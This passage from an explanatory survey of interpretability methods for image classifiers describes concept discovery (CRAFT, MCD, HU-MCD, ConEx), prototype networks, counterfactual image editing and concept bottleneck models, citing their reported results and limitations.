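Suppose a layer has three channels, and CRAFT has found the concepts "blade" = (2, 1, 0) and "leaves" = (0, 1, 3). A crop with the activations (4, 3, 3) contains two units of "blade" and one of "leaves", since 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3). None of these numbers can be negative, so concepts can't cancel each other out, which encourages the algorithm to find separate parts. For "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

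Some concepts mix several different things. This happens most in late layers, where networks tend to merge the features of a category because the final step only has to tell the categories apart. To split such a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and repeats the factorisation on them at an earlier layer, where the features are still separate. Users can split any new concept that is still unclear in the same way.

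**Measuring importance.** A concept that people recognise may still have no effect on the network's answer. To check this, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs them through the rest of the network. After many such trials, it calculates a total Sobol index for each concept, which is the share of the variation in the output that remains, on average, when all the other concepts stay fixed.

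For an output equal to 3 times the first random number plus the second, the total Sobol indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If the output is the product of the two numbers, both indices are about 0.57. They add up to more than 1 because each includes the effect of the concepts acting together. Total Sobol indices are therefore not shares of the score, unlike the values from Concept Relevance Propagation. They also have no sign, so a concept that strongly lowers the score has a high index, just like one that strongly raises it.

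**Locating a concept.** The remaining problem is to find which pixels produced a given amount of a concept. Most heatmap methods need to know how the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. But the amounts in U come from a search, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. Implicit differentiation instead computes the derivatives from a condition that the solution must meet.

In the simplest case, with one channel and one concept, the search finds the u that minimises ½(a − uw)². At the minimum, the slope is zero, so (uw − a)w = 0. This condition must still hold after a small change in the activation a, so u must change by 1/w for each unit of change in a. CRAFT uses the same reasoning for the full tables, including the rule against negative numbers, without retracing every step of the search. It can then apply a heatmap method, Grad-CAM in its main examples, to the amount of a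 concept instead of a category's score.

For example, a standard network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", and an ordinary heatmap did not explain why. The two most influential concepts that CRAFT found were "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear when they clear snow. CRAFT located the second concept on the astronaut's suit. The training images probably included no spacesuit like this one, so the network may have matched the trousers to the most similar thing in those images. "Dirt" and "ski pants" are human interpretations of the crops, so this explanation is only as reliable as the reader's judgement of what the crops have in common.

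CRAFT's concept maps show which pixels made the network detect each concept, and the Sobol index measures how much each concept matters for the output. A bright map may therefore belong to a concept that hardly affected the output. The maps also need not add up to the ordinary heatmap, so they do not strictly split it.

Fel and colleagues tested the importance scores by removing concepts from the activations, starting with the most important, and recording how quickly the category's score fell. They also did the reverse, adding concepts one at a time. In tests on 100,000 images, repeated five times, Sobol indices identified influential concepts better than the older TCAV score, which relies on the network's sensitivity to small changes. When they gave the network random weights, the concepts mostly reflected colour, as expected if CRAFT depends on what a network has learned.

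The factorisation has no unique solution, so another run may produce different concepts, although the test results varied little between runs. CRAFT also needs enough images of the category and a layer whose activations are never negative. Calculating the Sobol indices adds computation because the later part of the network has to run many times.

Besides factorisation, researchers can find such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a long list of patterns. Researchers use them mostly on language models, but also on vision models. The patterns can replace CRAFT's concepts, but finding where they appear and how they affect the answer still requires separate steps.

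### Accounting for what the concepts leave out

CRAFT's two tables only approximate the activations, and the part they miss may have influenced the answer. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) keeps track of the missing part. It also defines a concept as a subspace, meaning all the possible mixtures of a set of basic patterns, rather than as a single mixture of channels. A concept such as "wheel" can therefore vary without breaking up into several concepts.

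To find the subspaces, the method collects activations at many positions in many images. It expresses the activations at each position as a combination of those at a few other positions, and groups together those that help to express one another. For each group, it then calculates the main directions in which the members vary. Everything outside the resulting concepts goes into a leftover part called the orthogonal complement.

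The split is exact because of how many image networks end. The last layer of features, averaged over all positions, forms a list of numbers φ. The network multiplies each number by a weight for the category, adds up the results and adds a constant b, so the score is φ · w + b. If φ is the sum of one part for each concept and a leftover part, the score divides in the same way:

φ · w = φ₁ · w + φ₂ · w + … + φ(leftover) · w

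Each term is the relevance of one concept. Repeating the calculation at each position gives a map for every concept, and these maps add up to the score, apart from the constant. Vielhaben and colleagues call this a completeness relation, and it plays the same role as conservation in Concept Relevance Propagation.

The method also produces a second kind of map, which shows where a concept is present whether or not it affected the answer. The two kinds can differ considerably, as the correlation between a concept's presence and its positive relevance was only 0.45 across the test images. In a photograph of a police van, the method found concepts that looked like windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, a building and tyres. All five raised the score, the first two by far the most. The leftover part, mainly background, lowered it.

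The completeness relation can give false comfort, because it holds however bad the concepts are. If they capture almost nothing, the leftover part simply carries almost the whole score. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also calculate a completeness score:

η = 1 − |w(leftover)|² / |w|²

The score measures how much of the category's weights w lies within the concepts. A score of 1 means nothing relevant is left over. The score describes the category in general, so the leftover part may matter more or less for a particular image.

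To reach a score of 0.5 in one network, the method needed an average of 4.8 concepts per category, while a version limited to single, mutually perpendicular directions needed 146.7. The list of concepts is much shorter for a person to read, but it does not contain less information, because each concept had about 44 dimensions and together they covered roughly 210 directions. Broader concepts shorten the list further but are harder to tell apart. With a simpler grouping algorithm, an average of 2.7 concepts was enough, but they covered large, overlapping areas of the image.

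How much a few concepts can capture also depends on the network, even when the architecture is the same. With five concepts, the completeness score was 0.89 for a standard ResNet50 but only 0.49 for a ResNet50 trained with a different procedure. Even 30 concepts captured less of the second network than three captured of the first.

The exact split works only at a layer after which the network only averages, multiplies and adds, which in practice is the last layer of features. Many image networks have such a layer, including some vision transformers. Unlike Concept Relevance Propagation, the method cannot trace relevance through the earlier layers. Its maps have the coarse grid of the last layer, enlarged to the size of the image.

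### Following the outlines of objects

These coarse maps look like blurry blocks that may not line up with any object or part. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) address this with HU-MCD, which first cuts images into pieces with the Segment Anything Model, a program that outlines objects and their parts. The researchers used 400 images per category and kept every piece that covered at least 1% of its image. HU-MCD then groups the pieces by the activations they produce and calculates relevance as MCD does.

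Running a network on an irregular piece of an image raises the question of what to put around the piece, as it did in ACE. HU-MCD passes the outline of the piece through the network along with the image. After the first layer, it discards activations that depend only on the hidden area, so it does not need a fill colour. The first layer still receives a narrow band around the piece, because removing it would erase the shape of small parts such as a tyre. If a piece covers more than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD trims its edge so that a background piece does not reveal the outline of the object in front of it.

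Grobrügge and colleagues tested whether the concepts with the highest relevance were the ones the network needed. They hid the concept regions in 500 images, starting with the most relevant, and measured how quickly accuracy fell. They also began with hidden images and revealed the regions in the same order. HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD in both tests, although its advantage over MCD was smaller when regions were revealed. The images came from only ten categories, such as airliner, zebra and golden retriever, which are easy to tell apart, so the tests don't show whether the method can handle harder cases, such as separating two similar kinds of fox.

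HU-MCD's clean outlines come from the Segment Anything Model, which learned from outlines drawn by people. HU-MCD therefore looks for concepts in pieces that make sense to people, even if the network divides the image differently. When it divides an image into concept regions, it also assigns each piece to the single concept that is most active there. A red striped patch would be assigned to "red" or "stripes", even if the network used both. Relevance adds up within each run of the network, but HU-MCD runs the network separately on each piece, so the results aren't guaranteed to add up to the score for the whole image.

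### Starting from words

With all these methods, a person has to look at examples and work out what each concept is. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts with named concepts instead. The language model GPT-4o lists visible attributes for each category, such as "red shoulder patches" for a red-winged blackbird. GroundedSAM then searches the images for each attribute and outlines it. ConEx drops attributes that are too rare or cover too little of the object. It kept 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

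For each remaining concept, ConEx takes 100 outlined pieces that show it and 100 that show other concepts. It calculates the average activations of each group and subtracts one from the other. The result is a direction that stands for the concept in the network. To explain a new image, ConEx proceeds as follows:

1. It compares the activations at each position with the concept's direction, which gives a map of where the network detects the concept.
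2. It multiplies this map by the relevance that layer-wise relevance propagation assigns to the concept's channels. Places stay bright only if the concept is present and the network also used those channels there.
3. It hides the area where the concept is strongest and records how far the probability of the category falls. If the probability drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the concept gets a weight of 0.25.
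4. It multiplies each concept's map by its weight and adds the maps together to form one overall heatmap.

ConEx builds the overall heatmap from the concept maps rather than splitting an existing heatmap into exact portions. The concept maps do not add up to the category's score. If two concepts share channels, the same relevance can appear in both maps. ConEx limits the values where concepts overlap to stop them growing too large.

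The overall heatmap did well in the usual tests. One test adds the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the network's confidence rises, so a higher score is better. Another removes those pixels first, so a lower score is better. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, ConEx scored 59.1 for adding pixels and 8.5 for removing them, compared with 54.8 and 12.7 for Grad-CAM and 58.0 and 9.5 for the best competing heatmap. These scores measure the combined heatmap, so they don't show that each named concept is right. When Elisha and colleagues added and removed whole concepts instead, ConEx scored 51.2 and 8.7, while MCD scored 48.2 and 9.6.

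Much of the gain seems to come from weighting by concepts. When ConEx used Grad-CAM instead of layer-wise relevance propagation, its score for adding pixels was 58.7, higher than the 54.9 for Grad-CAM alone.

The most serious limitation of ConEx is that it can only find concepts that GPT-4o has proposed, and these describe what the category looks like rather than what the network has learned. ConEx also requires concepts to cover the object, which makes this worse. If a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them, "snow" would probably be left off the list or filtered out, and ConEx would divide the explanation among parts of the wolf. Elisha and colleagues present the exclusion of spurious features as a strength, but it is a serious fault for someone who wants to know whether a network depends on such a feature.

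ConEx is also slower than Grad-CAM because of its many stages, and it can't yet produce concept maps for individual images with vision transformers. These networks mix information between all parts of an image, so the activations at one position no longer describe only that position. ConEx can only measure how well concepts match what these networks have learned in general.

### Choosing between the methods

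| Method | What counts as a concept | What it needs besides the network | Do the maps add up to the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | A channel or a chosen group of channels | Images to serve as reference examples | Yes, within one layer, though only approximately with stabilised rules |
| CRAFT | A recurring mixture of channels | Many images of each category | No |
| MCD | A subspace of the last layer | Sample images to group | Yes, with the leftover part and the constant |
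| HU-MCD | A subspace found from outlined pieces | Sample images and a segmentation program | Only within each run of the network |
| ConEx | An attribute named by a language model | A language model, a segmentation program and sample images | No |

The best method depends on the question. Measuring how much of a score came from colour and how much from stripes requires maps that add up. A method that takes its concepts from the network is better for finding unexpected features, though some of its concepts may be hard to name. HU-MCD and ConEx are somewhat less open to unexpected features, but their concepts are easier to recognise. Later experiments tested how well people recognise them.

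None of the five methods shows how objects relate to one another. If a network distinguishes a person riding a horse from a person standing beside one, the maps for "person" and "horse" would show where each of them is, but not whether the network used their arrangement. Adding up the values in each map discards even the positions. A single channel might represent the whole scene, as the "animal on branch" channel seems to do, but its reference examples don't show whether it requires the animal to be on the branch or responds whenever feathers and wood appear in the same area.

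The same problem affects concepts that work only in combination. If a network needs both a red patch and a stripe to predict "Northern Flicker", each concept's share does not show that neither is enough alone. CRAFT's Sobol indices include such joint effects, but they give only one number per concept and do not show which concepts act together. Achtibat and colleagues mention research that uses logic programs to derive relations from heatmaps, which would add missing information such as "the red patch is above the stripe".

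## How can an explanation say whether colour, shape or texture mattered?

Concept maps can separate colour from shape only if the network keeps the two in different channels or directions and people can recognise which is which. A more direct test is to change one property of the image and see how the model responds. Some researchers do this with models that compare images with stored examples, and others use programs that edit photographs realistically.

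### Classifying by comparison

ProtoPNet is an image classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed to base its answers on comparisons with parts of training images. These stored parts are called prototypes. For a collection of 200 bird species, the network had ten prototypes per species. It classifies a new photograph as follows:

1. Its first layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with a list of numbers for the patch at each position.
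2. It compares every patch with every prototype, which is a list of the same length. It squares the differences between the two lists and adds them up to get a squared distance, d².
3. For each prototype, it takes the closest patch and converts the distance into a similarity score.
4. It multiplies the similarity scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the answer.

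The similarity score is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a patch identical to the prototype scores 9.2. A squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7.

In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototype of that species with a score of 6.499 and the wing matched another with 4.392. If both weights are 1, their starting value in training, these two matches add 10.891 to the total for the species.

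People can look at the prototypes because training replaces each one with the nearest patch from a real photograph of the same species. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, gives two further reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the last step is a simple weighted sum, and the answer depends only on the prototypes. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks. It was more accurate than the ordinary version with two of them, and at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate with the other four.

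The explanation shows which patch matched which prototype, but not what made them similar. Like a heatmap, the distance adds together information from different channels, so equal differences in a colour channel and a texture channel affect the similarity score equally. A prototype that shows a white pelican's head could stand for the white neck, the orange beak or the beak's shape.

Showing more examples can narrow this down. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) shows several training patches for each prototype, so viewers can look for what the patches have in common. If they share a texture but differ in colour, the prototype probably stands for the texture. But the patches often share several properties. In one case, they suggested that a prototype stood for the colour "and possibly the shape" of a bird's belly.

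### Altering one property at a time

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace this guess with a measurement. They make five altered copies of a photograph:

- **Hue:** shift the hue of every pixel.
- **Saturation:** blend the photograph with a greyscale copy of itself.
- **Contrast:** blend it with a uniform grey.
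- **Shape:** bend the picture by shifting its pixels along a wave.
- **Texture:** smooth out fine patterns with a filter that normally removes noise.

ProtoPNet then calculates the similarity to the prototype again for each copy, at the same position as before. The fall in similarity is the importance score of the property. Suppose a patch originally has a similarity of 5.0:

| Altered property | New similarity | Importance score |
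|---|---|---|
| Hue | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Saturation | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Contrast | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| Shape | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Texture | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In this made-up case, the patch matches mainly because of its texture. Each score is a separate drop in similarity, not a share of it, so the scores need not add up to 5.0.

These scores describe one photograph. To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average the scores over all training photographs, weighting each by its original similarity to the prototype. An unweighted average would be misleading, because most photographs do not contain the feature and altering them changes almost nothing. Suppose three photographs have similarities of 5.0, 3.0 and 0.5, and altering the texture lowers these by 2.5, 1.5 and 0. The weighted average is (5.0 × 2.5 + 3.0 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0) / 8.5 = 2.0, while the unweighted average is 1.3.

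One prototype came from a photograph of a Spotted Catbird, a green bird with pale dots. It also matched a patch from another species with different colours, and the scores showed that texture, contrast and shape had produced the match. The prototype represented the dotted pattern, and hue was unimportant, though a person would probably expect green to matter.

Two other prototypes were misleading in similar ways. One showed red webbed feet but responded much more to the red than to the shape. The other showed a red eye, but hue had a low score. To check these results, Nauta and colleagues looked at the best-matching photographs of other species. The first prototype matched red feet without webbing, and the second matched dark and light stripes around eyes that were not red. These checks are convincing, but they cover only a few selected prototypes.

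The evidence that the scores are stable is weaker. Nauta and colleagues calculated them from the training images and again from the test images, and reported no statistically significant difference. However, the p-values they give are extremely small, which would normally indicate a difference.

A stronger alteration would usually cause a larger fall, so Nauta and colleagues adjusted all five alterations to change the network's internal numbers by the same average amount. As a result, a property that the network hardly uses in general gets a stronger alteration than one it uses heavily. The researchers also kept the alterations mild, because a network can behave erratically on images unlike any it has seen. The hue changed by at most a tenth of the colour wheel, so a low score for hue means only that the match survives a small change of colour.

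The properties also overlap, since a filter that smooths feathers can soften their outlines too. With 2,000 prototypes and five properties, a single photograph has 10,000 scores, so someone has to select the few matches worth explaining.

### Keeping colour separate inside the model

A high score for hue doesn't show which hue the prototype depends on. In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) object that a statement such as "colour is important" leaves the reader asking which colour. They built a prototype network with two branches. One receives a greyscale copy of the photograph, so it can use shape and texture but not colour. The other receives a very small copy and processes each pixel separately, so it can use colour but not shape.

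At each position, LucidPPN multiplies the results of its greyscale and colour branches. If a bird's head matches a prototype at 0.9 in greyscale and 0.2 in colour, the combined match is 0.18, and a reader can see that the mismatch is mostly in colour. The explanation shows the prototype's greyscale patches next to a bar of the colours it responds to.

Pach and colleagues tested how much colour mattered by randomly shifting the hues of bird photographs while keeping their brightness. The accuracy of PIP-Net, an earlier prototype network, fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, while LucidPPN's fell from 81.9% to 71.7%. LucidPPN's greyscale branch alone stayed at 80.3% because it never receives the hue. For cars, adding the colour branch made no difference to accuracy, which makes sense because the same model of car comes in many colours.

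LucidPPN can't yet separate shape from texture. It is also a new kind of classifier, so it can't explain a network that is already trained.

### Which property do networks usually use?

If all image networks relied on the same property, people could fill in what an explanation leaves out. For several years, many researchers thought that standard networks relied mainly on texture, because of an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that this test was unfair because the texture also filled the background, which gave the network more evidence for texture than for shape.

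Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed images to reduce texture, removed colour, or cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape. A standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its original accuracy with reduced texture and 92% without colour. When the images were shuffled in a 6 by 6 grid, which breaks up the shapes of parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A ResNet50 trained with a newer procedure kept 62%, so the dependence on local shape was not built into the architecture.

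The pattern also varied by field, with networks for medical images depending more on colour and networks for aerial and satellite images depending more on texture. None of these tests isolates a property completely. The smoothing filter left about half of the measured texture, and shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces. The averages also can't show what a network used in a particular photograph, but they do show that a person looking at a heatmap can't safely assume the network relied on texture, or on shape.

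### Editing the image until the answer changes

The alterations so far are simple filters that affect the whole image. A counterfactual image is a copy in which a more specific edit, such as enlarging the pupils or closing the mouth, changes the model's output. For a photograph of a cat, the explanation might be that the classifier would have been less sure of "cat" if the pupils had been larger.

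*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) describes StylEx, a system that produces such images. Its main component is a generator, a network that draws realistic images from a list of numbers. Some of these numbers, called style controls, tend to change one visible feature each. An ordinary generator may leave out details that matter to the classifier, so StylEx includes the classifier in the generator's training. A second network, the encoder, summarises a photograph as numbers, and the generator redraws the photograph from these numbers and the classifier's output. Training mainly aims to make the new image look real, resemble the original and receive the same output from the classifier.

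StylEx then searches for the controls that affect the classifier:

1. It takes many images that the classifier did not assign to a chosen category, such as "dog".
2. It turns each style control up and down in every image and records how the score for "dog" changes.
3. It selects the control and direction that raise the score most on average. It ignores controls that raise the score in both directions.
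4. It sets aside the images for which this control had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.

StylEx produces a list of controls, each shown with a pair of pictures from before and after the change. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the top controls changed whether the mouth was open, the shape of the eyes and whether the ears were pointed or dropped. StylEx does not name the controls, so a person has to look at each pair and describe the difference.

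For a single photograph, StylEx can show the controls with the largest individual effects, or combine controls until the classifier's answer changes. In one case, three changes to a photograph of a diseased leaf each had a small effect, but together they made the classifier label the leaf healthy.

Lang and colleagues found that adjusting up to ten controls changed the answer for 93.9% of images with an age classifier and for all images with an eye disease classifier. With cats and dogs, ten controls were enough for only 25.0% of images, and it took 40 to reach 94%. When the eye disease classifier was left out of training, the generator drew only healthy eyes, and no image changed category.

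### What an edit shows that a heatmap can't

A heatmap can mark an eye, but it can't show that the eye's size mattered, or whether a larger eye would raise or lower the score. A pair of pictures, before and after an edit, can show both. The viewer compares them to see where the picture changed and how. An edit can also add something that was missing, such as glasses, which a heatmap can't mark.

The edit shows what would change the output, which may differ from what produced it. Suppose a network recognises a bird if it finds either a red patch or a striped wing, and the photograph contains both. Removing only the red patch does not change the output, even though the network detected it. A concept map could give both features a share of the score.

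Lang and colleagues also stress that their edits explain the classifier's behaviour rather than facts about the world. If adding glasses makes a classifier estimate a higher age, the cause may be a bias in its training images.

### Edits that change too much

An edit can show which property mattered only if the rest of the picture stays the same. GANalyze, an earlier method, simultaneously changed everything that distinguished a lion from a cheetah. The result was a plausible cheetah, but it did not show which of the differences the classifier had used.

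The opposite problem is an edit that people can't see. Tiny changes to many pixels often alter a network's output, as in the adversarial images that Nguyen and colleagues used to test heatmaps. Such an edit meets the basic requirements for a counterfactual image because it is small and changes the output, but it doesn't identify a feature that a person could recognise. Generators are meant to prevent this by keeping the edited image realistic.

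### Newer edits with diffusion models

StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier. Many newer methods use a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise in many small steps. To edit a photograph, they add some noise and then remove it, steering the removal towards a chosen classifier output. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME was the first method to make counterfactual images this way.

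The early versions often changed parts of the picture that had nothing to do with the answer. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) confines the edit to the pixels that affect the classifier most, about 5% of the image for a smile and 10% for most other tasks. It recalculates this region at every step, so the region can follow the mouth as the expression changes, and it runs more than 30 times as fast as its baseline. The location of the edit is more precise, but an edit confined to the mouth can still change the mouth's shape, colour and texture together.

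Realistic edits can also exploit quirks of one particular network. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) tested for this by training a second network to imitate the first and counting how many successful edits also changed the second network's answer. For a classifier of blond hair, 64.1% of DiME's successful edits did, compared with 97.8% for their own method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer. Their method searches for edits on a smoothed imitation of the classifier, so this test may favour it somewhat.

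Smooth Counterfactual Explorer also looks for several different edits of the same photograph. After finding one, it blocks that change and searches again. For the blond-hair classifier, darkening the hair changed the answer, but so did changing features associated with men and women, so a single edit would have revealed only one of these.

In another experiment, Bender and colleagues added a copyright tag to photographs so that it correlated with smiling. They then used the edits to correct the network, with a program simulating a fully informed user. Retraining removed 69.6% of the network's errors on images without this correlation, compared with 37.8% for the best of the three older methods.

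Other methods start from a list of attributes described in words. In *Explaining in Diffusion*, Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) use a model that handles both images and text to list visible attributes, from broad ones such as "beard" to specific types of beard. A diffusion model adds each attribute to a set of photographs, and their system, DiffEx, ranks the attributes by how much they change the classifier's output. They found that adding a collar made a classifier more likely to label an animal a dog, probably because collars were more common on dogs in the training images. DiffEx can also test combinations. Changing a person's lip colour or eye makeup alone hardly affected an age classifier, but changing both made it rate the person as much younger.

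DiffEx doesn't need a new generator for each classifier, and it names every edit. But it can find only attributes on the list, and an edit may change more than its name describes. When 50 people rated how well the edits avoided unrelated changes, the average was about 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that these extra changes could affect the classifier's score, and that effect would then be credited to the wrong attribute.

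Isolating a property can conflict with keeping the image realistic. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) show this in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* by trying to add beards to photographs of women, a combination that is rare in the training images. An older method, L-DVCE, succeeded in 74.8% of cases according to a separate classifier, but the beards looked pasted on. Their own method, C-VCE, succeeded in only 1.3% and mostly left out the beard, because it had learned that beards and female faces rarely appear together.

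Oueslati and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since C-VCE avoids unrealistic pictures. But someone who wants to know whether a classifier uses beards to tell men from women needs a picture in which only the beard changes. C-VCE also follows such correlations in other edits. When asked to make a face male, it removed the makeup as well, so either edit could explain a change in the classifier's answer.

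## How can an explanation put features into words and tie each word to a place?

A pair of edited images can show that a property mattered, but the viewer often still has to name it. Other explanations supply the words and connect them to places in the image. There are three ways to do this. A model can calculate its answer from named features, researchers can name the units of a trained model, or a separate component can write a justification for the answer.

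This example uses a photograph of an Eastern Bluebird, a songbird with a deep blue back and a rusty throat and breast. The outputs below are made up, but each has the form the method would produce.

| Method | Words | Place | Role of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning through named features | "Rusty throat" adds 1.2 to the score, "blue wings" adds 0.6 | A map or box for each phrase | The model calculates its answer from these scores |
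| Naming the units of a finished model | Channel 88, "reddish feathers", carries 30% of the score | A concept map of the channel | Labels that the model itself never uses |
| Writing a justification | "This is an Eastern Bluebird because it has a blue back and a rusty breast" | A map or box on the bird | A sentence that usually follows the answer |

### Answering through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built models of this kind for identifying birds and for grading arthritis in knee X-rays. The first stage, g, turns an image into a score for each concept on a fixed list, such as a wing colour or a beak shape. The second stage, f, receives only these scores:

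answer = f(g(image))

Almost any image network can take this form. Koh and colleagues resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match human labels. Their bird model used 112 yes-or-no attributes as its concepts. The labels for individual photographs were unreliable, so they took a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings".

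The two stages can be trained independently, in sequence, or together. Training them together adjusts the first stage's concept scores to improve the final answer. For birds, the joint version misidentified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with about 24% for the other two versions and 17.5% for an ordinary network. The concept predictions were wrong only about 3% of the time. On the X-rays, the joint version was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

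Because the model's answer depends on the input only through the concepts, a user can change a concept score and see how the answer changes. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, they can correct that score and the model will recalculate the severity. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. The answer therefore depends on the concept scores, but a score may not measure what its name suggests. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found models that predicted wing and tail attributes from the bird's head.

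The original design requires people to label every concept in the training images, and the model doesn't show where in an image it found each concept.

### A map for every concept

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, address both limits with a model called SALF-CBM. They start from a trained network and convert it in four steps:

1. The language model GPT lists features of each category, things that people often see around it and broader categories it belongs to. A filter drops phrases that are too long or too similar to a category's name or to each other. This left 370 concepts for birds and 4,741 for ImageNet.
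2. CLIP scores how well each phrase fits each part of every training image. CLIP consists of two networks that turn pictures and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and a fitting text get similar lists. To direct CLIP to one part of an image, the researchers draw a red circle around it. They repeat this at 49 positions.
3. A new layer learns to reproduce these scores by mixing the original network's channels at each position. Its output is one map per concept.
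4. The model condenses each map into a single number and multiplies it by a weight for each category. Training sets most of the weights to zero, so a few concepts account for each answer.

Only training requires GPT and CLIP. For a new photograph, the model adjusts each concept's activation to a common scale and multiplies it by the concept's weight to get its contribution. If "rusty throat" has an adjusted activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.6 for Eastern Bluebird, it adds 1.2 to the score, and its map shows where the model found it. The position has no separate effect on the answer because step 4 reduces the whole map to one number, so a general concept like "rusty feathers" could count the same on the throat as on the tail.

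The conversion has little effect on accuracy. SALF-CBM identified 74.4% of the birds, compared with 76.0% for the original network with a similarly restricted last layer. On ImageNet it did slightly better than the original, with 75.3% compared with 74.4%.

Benou and Riklin Raviv also tested how well the maps outline objects. Using the maps, they classified 76.9% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 73.0% for the best of six heatmap methods. But for this test they trained a version whose concepts were the ImageNet categories themselves, so the result is little evidence of whether a map for "beak" finds the beak.

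Users can also edit a concept's map in just one region. SALF-CBM had labelled a photograph of a traffic light "parking meter", and its maps showed mostly sign-related concepts at the lights. Increasing the values of "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region corrected the label. However, a single photograph can't show an ability to change colour. GPT had proposed that phrase for the concept list, and its map shows whatever CLIP matched with the words.

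### Matching descriptions to parts

The classifier in *PEEB* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses longer descriptions and links each to a part of the bird. The language model GPT-4 first describes 12 parts of each species, such as the beak, throat and wings. In each photograph, PEEB finds the 12 parts and draws a box around each. It then compares each part with the matching description for every species, adds up the 12 similarity scores for each species, and picks the species with the highest total.

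PEEB never receives the names of the species, so it has to rely on the descriptions. To check this, Pham and colleagues swapped the descriptions between species. Accuracy on 200 species fell from 64.3% to 0.9%, close to random guessing. An older CLIP-based method that used both names and descriptions fell only from 53.8% to 52.9%. A user might have taken its descriptions as the reasons for its predictions, although its accuracy depended almost entirely on the names.

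Users can change how PEEB classifies birds by editing its text descriptions. Pham and colleagues gave it a photograph of an Eastern Bluebird, a species not among its 200, and it classified the bird as an Indigo Bunting, which is also blue. They then added Eastern Bluebird as a new species by copying the bunting's 12 descriptions and rewriting those for the throat and wings. Without retraining, PEEB correctly identified the bird from the 201 options. The similarity between the wing description and the region PEEB had matched to it rose from 0.57 to 0.74.

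The part scores can also explain why PEEB rejected an alternative. A version for dogs correctly identified an Alaskan Malamute, and it rejected "Cairn Terrier" mainly because that breed's similarity scores for ears and body were both zero.

PEEB works best when all the parts are visible, because it may still give a hidden part a positive score. The network that processes the descriptions also has trouble with words such as "and", "or" and "not". Many of the descriptions are wrong too. When Pham and colleagues checked 20 species, 45% of GPT-4's descriptions did not match the birds. Training pairs these texts with photographs of the species, so PEEB can learn to match a false description to the right bird. A high score therefore shows that the text contributed to the answer, but not that the bird looks as described. Correcting some of the descriptions raised accuracy by 10 percentage points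 for the species concerned.

### Tying each attribute to its own part

Several later concept bottleneck models take their locations from other programs. VLG-CBM uses boxes from an object detector, and DCBM uses regions from a segmentation program. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) argues that SALF-CBM and DCBM can locate evidence but offer only limited ways to measure how much each region contributed to the answer.

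*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) builds the link between word and place into the model. The model divides a photograph of a bird into a 32 by 32 grid. For each of 12 body parts, it gives every cell a weight and combines the cells into a summary of the part. It predicts each of 293 attributes using only the summary of the part that attribute describes, so "white throat" can't depend on the summary of the wing. It predicts another 19 attributes, which describe overall size and shape, from a summary of the whole bird.

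This fixed assignment doesn't guarantee that the "throat" summary comes from the throat. Ramachandram therefore trained the model with different numbers of photographs in which people had marked the parts, and measured how often the cell with the highest weight lay within one cell of the correct point.

| Training photographs with marked parts | Highest weight in the right place | Species correct |
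|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| About 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| About 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 5,394 | 70.4% | 88.9% |

A few dozen marked photographs were enough to produce most of the improvement. The model was nearly as accurate when its locations were almost always wrong, so users can't judge the locations by the model's accuracy. Even when a location is correct, the model may still be using information from elsewhere in the image, because the features come from a vision transformer and each cell already contains information from the rest of the image. The method suits photographs of a single object in a typical pose.

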